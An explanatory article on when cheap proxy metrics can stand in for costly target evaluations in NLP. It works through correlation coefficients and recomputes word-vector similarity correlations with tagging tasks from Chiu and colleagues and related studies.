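# When Can a Cheap Metric Replace a Costly One? Testing Proxy Measures in Natural Language Processing

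## Proxy measures, target measures and correlation

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. Most of these systems are now trained models, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to large amounts of text rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training often produces more models than a team can test fully. Suppose that a team has 25 trained models and can pay for the full test on only three. A common solution is to compute a quick score for all 25 and send the top three to the full test. This works if the quick score predicts the full test result, which researchers can check by measuring both on enough models.

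The quick score is a proxy, an easily computed measure that people use in place of another. The target measure is the result that the proxy should predict, which takes more resources to obtain. The model population is the set of trained models on which somebody has compared the two. If the team had both scores for all 25 of its own models, it would not need the proxy, so its grounds for trusting the quick score come from some other population, perhaps last year's models, smaller models, or models that another group trained.

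In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use accuracy on hard reasoning tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science, as the target. To compute the proxy, they feed a model a worked solution written by a human or machine expert and measure how well the model predicts each next piece of text. This takes only one pass through the solution because the model doesn't have to produce its own answer.

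### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

An extrinsic evaluation puts a model into an application and measures how well, or how fairly, the application works. The textbook chapter *N-Gram Language Models* gives the example of running a speech recogniser with each of two language models and comparing the accuracy of the transcriptions. An intrinsic evaluation measures the model directly, without an application. The standard intrinsic measure for language models is perplexity, a per-word measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The chapter compares three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Perplexity was 962 for the model that used no preceding words, 170 for the one that used one, and 109 for the one that used two.

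Intrinsic tests usually serve as proxies and extrinsic tests as targets, but the two pairs of terms mean different things. "Intrinsic" describes where a measurement takes place, and "proxy" describes how it is used. A small, cheap application can be a proxy for a large, expensive one. A proxy is always a proxy for a particular target, so it also matters which application the target is. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, compared six kinds of word vectors and found that the best kind for marking noun phrases was not the best for telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

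### Word vectors and how skip-gram learns them

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. It is learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, because words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Word vectors suit the study of proxies because people can train many sets of them and because they have well-known proxy and target measures.

One widely used method is skip-gram, part of the word2vec software package. It learns from each word's context window, the stretch of text on either side of the word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example "a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch". With a window of two words on each side, the context of "apricot" is "tablespoon", "of", "jam" and "a".

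Training then goes as follows. Every word in the vocabulary gets two vectors filled with random numbers, one (w) for when it stands in the centre of a window and one (c) for when it appears as context. For a pair that occurred in the text, such as "apricot" and "jam", the algorithm multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product, c·w. A squashing function turns it into a probability that the two words really are neighbours:

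P(neighbours) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w))

The algorithm also draws k random words, say "matrix" and "Tolstoy", and computes the same probability for "apricot" with each of them. It then shifts all these vectors so that the probability rises for "jam" and falls for the random words. The larger the error, the larger the shift. If "jam" already has a probability of 0.9, its vector moves by a tenth of the centre vector times a small step size; at 0.5 it moves by half. After many passes over many windows, words that appear near the same words have vectors that point in similar directions, because they have been shifted towards the same context vectors. The user keeps the centre vectors, or adds each word's two vectors together, and discards the neighbour-prediction step.

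In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) define skip-gram's objective as maximising the average log probability of the words around each word. An exact calculation would run over the entire vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words, at every step. Comparing against a handful of random words avoids that. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 random words useful for small collections of text and as few as 2 to 5 sufficient for large ones.

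Short windows tend to place a word's vector near those of words of the same kind, and long windows near those of words on the same topic. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment on "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two, the nearest words were other fictional schools, such as "Sunnydale", and with a window of five they were words from the same books, such as "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Varying the window is therefore an easy way to produce a population of models that differ in one known respect.

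"Nearest" here refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin work it out on simple vectors that just count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a word: (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine of "information" with "digital" is 0.996, and with "cherry" it is 0.018. Dividing by the lengths matters because frequent words have longer count vectors, which would otherwise look similar to everything. In learned vectors the division does not remove the influence of word frequency completely, as Schnabel and colleagues found.

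The most common intrinsic test of word vectors uses cosine similarity. People rate pairs of words for similarity, and a set of vectors is scored by the correlation between its cosines and the ratings. In the SimLex-999 collection, "vanish" and "disappear" have a rating of 9.8 out of 10, and "hole" and "agreement" have 0.3. Another test uses analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, wrote that they believed accuracy on their analogy test should be positively correlated with usefulness in certain applications. Later researchers came to doubt this. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, took the stricter view that an intrinsic test of word vectors has little value in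 itself and that its main purpose is to be a proxy for the application.

Readers new to the subject easily confuse two correlations. The word-similarity score is itself a correlation, computed over word pairs within one model. Whether that score is a good proxy depends on a second correlation, between the score and the target, computed across models.

### Three correlation coefficients

The second correlation uses a proxy score x and a target score y for each of n models. The invented example below has five models, and rank 1 is the lowest score.

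| Model | Proxy score | Target score | Proxy rank | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 71 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 42 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 44 | 73 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 46 | 72 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 68 | 84 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The numerator grows when models that are above average on the proxy are also above average on the target, and the denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. In the table, the averages are 48 and 74, the numerator is 256 and the denominator is √(520 · 130) = 260, so r = 0.98. Model E contributes 200 of the numerator's 256.

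Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. When no two models tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four models are off by one rank, so the sum is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if both measures put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

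τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Five models make ten pairs. The measures disagree on the order of A and B and of C and D, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 8 out of 10. It carries the same information as τ when there are no ties, and it is easier to explain to decision-makers.

For the same five models, r, rho and tau are thus 0.98, 0.80 and 0.60, and all three are correct. Pearson's r measures how close a relation is to a straight line, so a proxy that orders every model perfectly along a curve gets less than 1. A single extreme point can also change r greatly. Without model E, r drops from 0.98 to 0.60, while rho falls to 0.60 and tau to 0.33. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives a similar case from the evaluation of translation metrics, in which one far-off point raised r to 0.99 while tau was 0.82. With so few models,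 each coefficient also has a wide confidence interval, the range of values that the data leave plausible.

Rho and tau ignore the distances between scores. Model E's target score could be 75 or 99 and neither would change. For the same reason, both count a swap between two nearly equal models in full, even though the swap may be only noise. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) names this as a drawback when many systems have very similar scores. Tau has a further weakness when scores tie. Deutsch and colleagues construct a case with six translations, four of which have the same human score. One metric ties those four correctly but swaps the other two, which is one error in 15 pairs. Another puts all six in strict order and so gets the six tied pairs wrong. The common variant of tau that adjusts for ties gives the two metrics 0.78 and 0.77, while pair accuracy that credits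 correct ties gives them 0.93 and 0.60.

Ties are rare in a system-level correlation, where each point is a model's average score, as in the table. An item-level correlation uses single outputs as points, such as translated sentences, and ties are common. In the English-to-German data of Deutsch and colleagues, people gave both translations the same score in 53% of the pairs.

### Four claims behind one correlation

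"The proxy correlates with the target" can mean that the proxy ranks very different models correctly, that it separates two models that are close in performance, that a higher proxy score after a change to a model shows the change helped, or that the proxy predicts the target's value. A team would act differently on each of these claims, and a single coefficient cannot support all four.

The easiest claim to establish is that a proxy can rank very different models. In the table, all seven pairs that lie at least four points apart on the proxy are in the right order. Patel and colleagues tested this claim on 18 reasoning models from six families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters (the fitted numbers inside a model). On benchmarks held out when choosing the proxy, their best proxy reached an average ρ of 0.81, against 0.36 for a standard measure of how well a model predicts general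 web text. This claim is most of what the team with 25 varied models and three full tests needs, because testing three models leaves some room for error in ranking the leaders.

The proxy is less reliable for ranking close models. Three pairs in the table are just two points apart on the proxy, and it orders only one of them correctly. The correlation is still 0.98 because the models' scores are spread widely, so small disagreements between close models barely affect it. If model E did not exist and the budget covered one full test, the team would test D, which scores 72, and miss C, which scores 73. A proxy that works for similar models may also not work for different ones. Perplexity can compare two versions of a language model, but only when both use the same vocabulary, which models from different families often do not.

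Showing that a change helped requires comparing the same model before and after it. A correlation over a population compares models that may differ in size, training text and algorithm, and any of these can raise both scores. A change can also improve the proxy without improving the target. If sentences from the test text slip into the training text, for example, perplexity on that test improves but the speech recogniser gets no better for its users. *N-Gram Language Models* therefore treats perplexity as a convenient measure that usually improves along with applications, and advises confirming an improvement in a real task where possible. In their second experiment, on the choice of training text, Patel and colleagues came closer to showing that a change helped. They knew the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter target model after training on each of 25 candidate collections. They took the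 proxy scores from models of 4 to 90 million parameters trained on the same collections. The proxy ordered pairs of collections as accurately as direct testing of small models did, with roughly a ten-thousandth of the computation. This is good evidence about changes of training text, but not about other changes, such as a new training algorithm.

Predicting the target's value asks for more than the right order. All three coefficients stay exactly the same if every target score in the table drops by ten points, so a high correlation in one setting says nothing about the level of the scores in another. The line that best fits models A to D is

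target = 58.6 + 0.3 × proxy

The fitted line forecasts a score of 79 for model E, whose true score is 84. The forecast correctly ranks E first, but a team that releases only models above 80 would have rejected its best one. The relevant evidence is the size of the error on models not used to fit the line. Patel and colleagues measured this in a third experiment, where they used early stages of training to forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computation. Their error was about half that of the alternatives.

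Some claims imply others. A forecast that is reliably within two points of the target score will also correctly rank models that are ten points apart, as long as they resemble the models used to build the forecast. It cannot reliably rank two models that are one point apart, and it may not hold for kinds of change that were absent from the data.

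## A worked example: word similarity scores and tagging accuracy

The usual proxy for the quality of word vectors is a word similarity score. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) compared these scores with the accuracy of programs that label the words in a text. They tested only nine sets of vectors and printed every score, so a reader can recompute their correlations by hand.

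### Nine sets of vectors and three labelling tasks

Chiu and colleagues trained a population of nine skip-gram models on 3.8 billion words and punctuation marks of English, more than half of it from Wikipedia. The models differ only in their context window, which was 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 16, 20, 25 or 30 words on either side. All other settings were the word2vec defaults.

That setting is a maximum. As Lison and Kutuzov (2017), in *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models*, explain, word2vec draws the actual window for each word at random from 1 up to the maximum L. A neighbour d words away enters training with probability

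P = (L − d + 1) / L

At L = 30, the adjacent word always enters, a word 15 places away enters about half the time, and a word 30 places away one time in 30. Even the widest window gives the most weight to close neighbours, but it also includes many distant words that a window of 1 excludes.

Chiu and colleagues used eight collections of word pairs with human ratings as proxies, and computed the word similarity scores with Spearman's rho. The collections ranged from MC-30, with 30 pairs, to MEN, with 3,000. WordSim-353 was perhaps the most widely used, and SimLex-999 was still quite new.

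The targets were three standard labelling tasks. Part-of-speech tagging marks each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Chunking divides a sentence into short phrases, so that in "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope" the first two words form one noun phrase. Named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. Chiu and colleagues scored part-of-speech tagging by accuracy, the share of words with the right label, and the other two tasks by F-score, which combines the share of the program's phrases that are correct with the share of the true phrases that it finds.

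For each task and each set of vectors, Chiu and colleagues trained a small neural network whose only inputs were the vectors and capitalization patterns of five words at a time. They kept the vectors frozen, so training adjusted only the network. This lowered accuracy somewhat, because a network that can also adjust its vectors can fit them to the task, but it made the differences between the nine sets easier to see. A team that lets its network adjust the vectors may well find smaller differences.

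### The correlations by hand

These are the scores for three of the eight collections and for all three tasks:

| Window | WordSim-353 | MTurk-771 | SimLex-999 | Chunking | Named entities | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6211 | 0.5890 | 0.3439 | 0.9143 | 0.8522 | 0.9691 |
| 2 | 0.6524 | 0.6012 | 0.3300 | 0.9070 | 0.8473 | 0.9680 |
| 4 | 0.6658 | 0.6060 | 0.3177 | 0.9058 | 0.8474 | 0.9672 |
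| 5 | 0.6732 | 0.6055 | 0.3144 | 0.9052 | 0.8475 | 0.9674 |
| 8 | 0.6839 | 0.6047 | 0.3005 | 0.8982 | 0.8474 | 0.9654 |
| 16 | 0.6991 | 0.6007 | 0.2909 | 0.8821 | 0.8410 | 0.9614 |
| 20 | 0.6994 | 0.5962 | 0.2873 | 0.8761 | 0.8432 | 0.9592 |
| 25 | 0.7002 | 0.5931 | 0.2811 | 0.8694 | 0.8399 | 0.9560 |
| 30 | 0.6981 | 0.5933 | 0.2705 | 0.8604 | 0.8374 | 0.9531 |

Scores on all three tasks were highest with a window of 1. From the narrowest window to the widest, they fell by 5.4 percentage points for chunking, 1.6 for part-of-speech tagging and 1.5 for named entity recognition, while the WordSim-353 score rose almost throughout.

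To get Spearman's rho for WordSim-353 against chunking, rank the nine models on each measure, with 1 for the lowest score, and square the differences:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Chunking rank | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| d² | 64 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 25 |

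The squares add up to 228, and with nine models

ρ = 1 − (6 × 228) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 1.90 = −0.90

Nine models make 36 pairs, and the two measures put only three of those pairs in the same order. The SimLex-999 score falls at every step, as the chunking score does, so the two sets of ranks are identical, every d is zero and ρ = 1.00.

The same calculation for all eight collections gives this table:

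| Collection | Chunking | Named entities | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| MC-30 | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.90 |
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| YP-130 | −0.82 | −0.93 | −0.88 |
| MTurk-287 | −0.57 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Rare Word | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.40 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Some of these values differ from the published ones. The paper's Rare Word row (−0.57, −0.29 and −0.50) repeats the MTurk-287 row and does not match the printed scores. The paper gives −0.50 for YP-130 against part-of-speech tagging, but the correlation calculated from the scores is −0.88. The difference for MTurk-771 against named entities is smaller (0.37 in print, about 0.34 here). The paper's discussion also lists MTurk-287 as the second collection with positive correlations, but the figures quoted there are for MTurk-771. None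 of these discrepancies changes the sign of a correlation. Six of the eight collections correlate negatively with all three tasks, as Chiu and colleagues report.

They conclude that choosing vectors at random would be better than choosing them by their scores on any of those six collections. For a team that takes the top-scoring set, this is true of every collection except Rare Word. The set with the best Rare Word score has a window of 5, and it beats the average of the nine sets on every task, with 0.905 against 0.891 on chunking. Rho depends on the whole ranking, while the team cares only about the top of it.

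### Similarity and relatedness

Chiu and colleagues attribute the difference between SimLex-999 and the other collections to what people had rated. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built SimLex-999 to separate similarity from relatedness. (Korhonen is an author of both papers.) A car is similar to a bike, since both have wheels and carry people. A car is related to petrol because the two go together, but they are different kinds of thing. The WordSim-353 instructions blurred this distinction, and its raters gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10. When Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the same pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions, which contrast the two relations explicitly, the average rating was 4.07 instead of 5.91.

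Narrow windows favour similarity and wide windows favour relatedness, as with the neighbours of "Hogwarts". In the sentence about the Australian scientist, from Levy and Goldberg's (2014) *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, a window of 1 around "discovers" contains "scientist" and "star", the discoverer and the thing discovered. A window of 2 adds "Australian" and "with", and a window of 3 adds "telescope". Distant words indicate the topic of a sentence more than the role of the word in the middle. Turney (2013) illustrates the contrast in *Domain and Function* with "carpenter", which shares a domain with "wood" and a function with "mason".

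Tagging depends more on a word's grammatical function than on its topic. A tagger can more easily recognise "discovers" as a verb if its vector lies near that of "finds", but being near "telescope" does not help. On this account, narrow context windows are good for both tagging and SimLex-999, while wide windows raise the score on any dataset that gives high ratings to related but dissimilar words.

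Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues (2019) provide direct evidence for one part of this account in *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models*. They trained vectors with different window sizes and measured the share of a word's nearest neighbours that had the same part of speech. With skip-gram, as the window widened from 1 to 15, the share fell from 66% to 39% for adjectives, from 78% to 66% for nouns and from 51% to 41% for verbs.

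The other part, that similarity ratings explain the success of SimLex-999, has weaker support. Earlier researchers had divided WordSim-353 into WS-Sim, whose high-rated pairs are similar, and WS-Rel, whose high-rated pairs are related but not similar. Chiu and colleagues scored their vectors on both. Between windows 1 and 30, the WS-Rel score rose from 0.543 to 0.651 and the WS-Sim score from 0.747 to 0.778. The smaller rise for WS-Sim fits the explanation, though Chiu and colleagues claim only that it gives some support. But the WS-Sim score still rose, and its correlation with chunking, computed as above, is −0.57, against −0.95 for WS-Rel. If similarity ratings were enough to make a collection a good proxy for chunking, WS-Sim should have correlated positively with it.

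Hill and colleagues had already pointed out that all of WS-Sim's low-rated pairs are unrelated words, so it contains no pairs like "coffee" and "cup" that are related but dissimilar. Vectors that capture only relatedness can therefore do well on it. This means WS-Sim can't properly test the explanation, because scores on it would rise with the window whether or not the explanation is right.

Another difficulty is that SimLex-999 deliberately pairs only words with the same part of speech. Its scores therefore cannot show whether the vectors separate nouns from verbs, which is much of what a part-of-speech tagger needs. Narrow windows may improve both SimLex-999 scores and tagging, but for partly different reasons.

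### Only the window varies

The nine sets of vectors differ only in window size, so each score can be plotted as a curve against window size. A rank correlation between two such curves mostly measures whether they go in the same direction.

The SimLex-999 score ranks the nine sets in order of window size, smallest first, so ranking them by window size alone gives the same correlations with the three tasks (1.00, 0.85 and 0.98). In this population, the score adds nothing to knowing the window size. Any other quantity that falls steadily as the window grows would do equally well. Training speed probably would, since a wider window gives the algorithm more word pairs to process.

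The failures of the other collections are open to the same doubt. The correlation between MEN and chunking is −0.98 because, in these nine models, MEN scores rose and chunking scores fell as the window grew. If that pattern held in general, the correlation would be almost as useful as one of +1.00, and a team could pick the vectors with the lowest MEN score. But vectors filled with random numbers would score about zero on MEN and would also label words badly.

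When a similarity score doesn't rise or fall steadily with window size, its correlation with chunking depends on which windows are included. The MTurk-771 score rises up to a window of 4 and then falls. Its correlation with chunking is 0.28 over all nine windows, −0.60 over windows 1 to 8, and 0.83 if only the window of 1 is left out. For YP-130, the correlation is −0.82 over all nine windows and 0.10 over windows 1 to 8. A team that would never consider a window of 30 could get quite different correlations from the same table.

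The direction of a curve can also change with the software and the algorithm. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained skip-gram vectors with windows of 1 and 5, three times each. Like Chiu and colleagues, they found that SimLex-999 scores were higher at 1, while MEN, WordSim-353 and MC-30 scores were higher at 5. Lison and Kutuzov tested 192 skip-gram models trained on news text and film subtitles, and also found that narrow windows did best on SimLex-999. But Hill and colleagues saw only a negligible gain on SimLex-999 when they reduced the skip-gram window from 10 to 2.

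Hershcovich and colleagues got different results with fastText, a relative of word2vec that also learns vectors for pieces of words. When they widened the skip-gram window from 2 to 15, the SimLex-999 score fell by 20%, and the WordSim-353 and MEN scores fell by 3% and 2%. In the study by Chiu and colleagues, the WordSim-353 and MEN scores rose by 7% and 5% between windows 2 and 16. Hershcovich and colleagues did not measure any labelling task, but if labelling accuracy also falls with wider windows in their set-up, WordSim-353 and MEN would correlate positively with it there. They also tried CBOW, the other word2vec algorithm, which predicts a word from its neighbours. With CBOW, widening the window raised the WordSim-353 score by 24% and barely changed the SimLex-999 score, so SimLex-999 would have been little help in choosing a window.

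The target's curve also varies between tasks. Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, found that narrow windows helped a program that analyses sentence structure, but they found no clearly best choice for named entity recognition on the news text that Chiu and colleagues used.

### Differences smaller than the noise

In named entity recognition, the sets with windows of 2, 4, 5 and 8 have F-scores of 0.8473, 0.8474, 0.8475 and 0.8474. These four sets are in the middle of the ranking. Only 0.02 percentage points separate the best of them from the worst, but their order still counts fully toward rho.

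Chiu and colleagues report one score for each window, with no repeated runs, although skip-gram training and the labelling network both start from random numbers. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) documents how a different random start in skip-gram training can change which words are nearest to a given word. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, measured the effect on labelling networks by training several hundred network designs twice each, changing only the random start. On the same named entity data, the median difference between the two runs was 0.38 percentage points, and one time in twenty it was more than 1.08. For chunking and part-of-speech tagging the median was 0.17. They used a different and larger kind of network, and for part-of-speech tagging they trained on only 500 sentences, so their figures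 are a rough guide to the noise in the nine models. Even so, 0.02 points is about a twentieth of the median difference they found on the named entity data.

If the four middle models had ranked in order of window size, with the narrowest best, rho between SimLex-999 and named entity recognition would have been 0.98. In the opposite order, it would have been 0.82. Chance could have produced the published 0.85 or other values in this range. The correlation would be positive in any order of these four, because the models with the narrowest and widest windows set the overall trend. The trend in chunking is more reliable, since its 5.4-point difference is far larger than the noise that Reimers and Gurevych measured, although the 0.06-point difference between windows 4 and 5 is not.

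Noise affects the proxies too. WordSim-353 scores at windows 16, 20, 25 and 30 lie within 0.0021 of each other, and all three pairs of windows on which WordSim-353 and chunking agree come from the slight dip at 30. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) criticises researchers for consistently leaving out significance tests when they compare two sets of vectors on such scores. It describes a suitable one, Steiger's test, which checks whether two models' rankings differ significantly in how well they match the same human ranking. Even if every score were exact, any correlation computed from nine points would have a wide confidence interval.

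### What follows for choosing vectors

One strength of the design is that Chiu and colleagues changed only the window. The fall in chunking scores must therefore come from the window or from noise, and it is too large for noise. Narrow windows are better for chunking with English skip-gram vectors of this size, kept frozen in a network of this kind. A comparison of vectors that differed in many ways could not have isolated this effect.

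The study also shows that a better word similarity score does not always mean better vectors for an application. From window 1 to window 25, the WordSim-353 score rose from 0.62 to 0.70 while chunking performance fell by 4.5 points. A team that tunes its window by WordSim-353 therefore has good reason to stop. WordSim-353 may still separate vectors trained on a million words from vectors trained on a billion, or one algorithm from another, since the study did not include models that differed in these ways.

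The good result for SimLex-999 is narrower than it looks for the same reason. Chiu and colleagues showed that when a change of window raises the SimLex-999 score, it tends to raise labelling accuracy too, but this doesn't establish that the two rise together after other changes. Their nine scores run only from 0.27 to 0.34. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports scores of 0.37 to 0.48 for other methods that give each word a single fixed vector, and 0.69 for newer embedding models that receive a short prompt along with the word. The results for the nine models don't establish whether vectors that score 0.48 label text better than vectors that score 0.34. To find out, researchers would have to keep the window fixed, vary the training text, the algorithm or the length of the vectors, and check whether SimLex-999 still ranks the models by labelling accuracy.

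## What other word-vector studies found

Chiu and colleagues changed only the context window. Other researchers compared vectors that differ in algorithm, length, kind of context or language, and some found strong positive correlations between a proxy measure and performance in an application. Correlations tend to be high for applications that depend on word meaning, such as sentiment classification (separating favourable reviews from unfavourable ones), but are mostly low or inconsistent for labelling and parsing.

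### Six algorithms and two applications

Schnabel and colleagues compared six algorithms, each producing vectors of 50 numbers from Wikipedia text. CBOW and C&W (named after Collobert and Weston) learn by prediction, as skip-gram does. GloVe, TSCCA, Hellinger PCA and random projection compress a table of how often words occur near each other. Random projection does this with random weights, so its results are roughly the worst to expect.

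They ran 14 intrinsic tests on each set of vectors, covering word similarity, analogies, sorting words into categories, and judging how typical a noun is as the subject or object of a verb. The target tasks were noun-phrase chunking and sentiment classification of 50,000 film reviews. The table gives the score on one similarity collection (MEN), the average over all 14 tests, and the two target scores.

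| Algorithm | MEN | Average of 14 tests | Chunking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 70.7 | 58.6 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 64.6 | 53.4 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 56.7 | 44.2 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| C&W | 57.5 | 43.0 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 21.3 | 23.1 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projection | 11.3 | 16.2 | 93.90 | 62.95 |

The average intrinsic score and the sentiment score rank the six sets in the same order, except that GloVe and TSCCA swap places (ρ = 0.94). Only six of the 720 possible orders agree this well or better, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Part of the agreement comes from the two weak methods at the bottom, since Pearson's r falls from 0.93 over all six sets to 0.73 over the top four.

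With chunking, ρ is 0.06, and it falls to −0.67 if random projection is left out. One reason is that the chunker already used other information about the words. It scored 93.78 without any vectors, and the best set added only 0.34 points. Scores with the six sets differ by at most 0.22 points, compared with almost 13 points for sentiment. Still, the order is not all noise, since C&W beat CBOW by a statistically significant margin even though CBOW had the best average on the intrinsic tests.

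The sentiment scores also show that a proxy can rank the candidates well even when none of them is worth using. A classifier that used only the word counts from each review scored 88.90, far above all six sets of vectors.

Blair, Merhav and Barry (2016), in *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations*, used the same six sets to check a new proxy, WikiSem500. Each test item is a group of seven or eight things of one kind plus an intruder. One group contains Mordor, Rohan, the Shire and Arnor, which are fictional countries, and one of its intruders is Donkey Kong. The program leaves out each word w in turn and averages the cosines among the remaining words:

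c(w) = Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) / [(n − 1)(n − 2)]

Here n is the number of words including the intruder, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs that do not involve w. The vectors pass if the average is highest when the intruder is left out. Blair and colleagues generated the groups automatically from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. People allowed to consult Wikipedia found the intruder 68.9% of the time.

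Scores on WikiSem500 correlated with sentiment classification at r above 0.97, and weakly or not at all with chunking. The sentiment scores are the same ones as in the table above, so this result adds limited new evidence. Scores on MEN, an ordinary similarity test, correlate with those sentiment scores at r = 0.94, and six models are too few to show that 0.97 is better than 0.94. WikiSem500 also favours vectors trained on Wikipedia. GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia alone found 50% of the intruders, and those trained on news text found 45%.

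### Comparing vectors with hand-made word features

Similarity tests compare word vectors with people's ratings. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) proposed QVEC, which instead compares the vectors with features that linguists had already assigned to words. A year later, Tsvetkov and colleagues revised it as QVEC-CCA.

Both measures start from a table of features. The table for meaning covers 4,199 words and comes from texts in which annotators had marked the senses of nouns and verbs. Each sense belongs to one of 41 broad categories, and a word's features are the shares of its occurrences that fall in each category. "Fish" has 0.68 for animal and 0.16 for food, while "duck" has 0.31 for animal and 0.69 for motion. A second table, for grammar, gives the shares of 45 part-of-speech labels for 10,865 words. "Light", for example, is a noun 52% of the time and an adjective 41%.

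QVEC correlates each position in the word vectors, such as the 17th number of every word's vector, with each feature across all words. It assigns each position to the feature it correlates with best and adds up these correlations over all positions.

A flaw in this procedure is that rotating the vectors can change QVEC, even though every angle and distance between the words stays the same. In an invented example, the vectors are (1, 1) for "trout", (1, −1) for "eagle", (−1, 1) for "spoon" and (−1, −1) for "lamp", and the only feature is "animal", which is 1 for the first two words and 0 for the others. The first position correlates perfectly with the feature and the second not at all, so QVEC is 1.00. Rotating all four vectors by 45 degrees gives each position a correlation of 0.71 with the feature, which raises QVEC to 1.41. The direction of the axes in learned vectors is arbitrary, so such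 a difference is meaningless. QVEC also tends to increase with the number of positions in the vectors, because it is a sum over positions.

QVEC-CCA avoids the problem with canonical correlation analysis. This method chooses one weight for each position in the vectors and one for each feature. Every word then has two numbers, the weighted sum of its vector and the weighted sum of its features. The method picks the weights that make Pearson's r between these two numbers, computed over all words, as high as possible. That maximum is the score:

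QVEC-CCA = max r(Xᵀv, Sᵀw), over all weights v and w

X holds the word vectors and S holds the features, with one column per word. In the example, weights of 1 and 0 recover the animal feature before the turn, and equal weights recover it afterwards, so the score is 1.00 both times. The score can't exceed 1 however long the vectors are, but longer vectors still have some advantage because an extra position can raise the maximum and never lower it. Since only the best-matching combination counts, a single strong contrast, such as nouns against verbs, could produce a high score by itself.

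Tsvetkov and colleagues tested both measures on 21 sets of vectors from CBOW, skip-gram, variants of the two, GloVe, and an older method that compresses word counts. Some sets had also been adjusted using a dictionary-like resource. The table gives Pearson's r between each proxy and each of five targets. QVEC and QVEC-CCA used the meaning features for the first three targets and the grammar features for the other two.

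| Proxy | Topic of a text | Metaphor detection | Sentiment | Part of speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| QVEC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

QVEC-CCA correlates positively with every target, which none of the three similarity collections does. It leads by a wide margin on sentiment and metaphor, is level with MEN on the topic task and with SimLex-999 on part-of-speech tagging, and does worse than WordSim-353 on parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure). Adding the meaning features to the grammar features raised QVEC-CCA's correlation with parsing from 0.50 to 0.63 and left its correlation with tagging unchanged. Tsvetkov and colleagues explain that parsing also draws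 on meaning, for instance on which nouns can be the subject of a verb. But the same addition lowered the original QVEC's correlation with parsing from 0.39 to 0.37.

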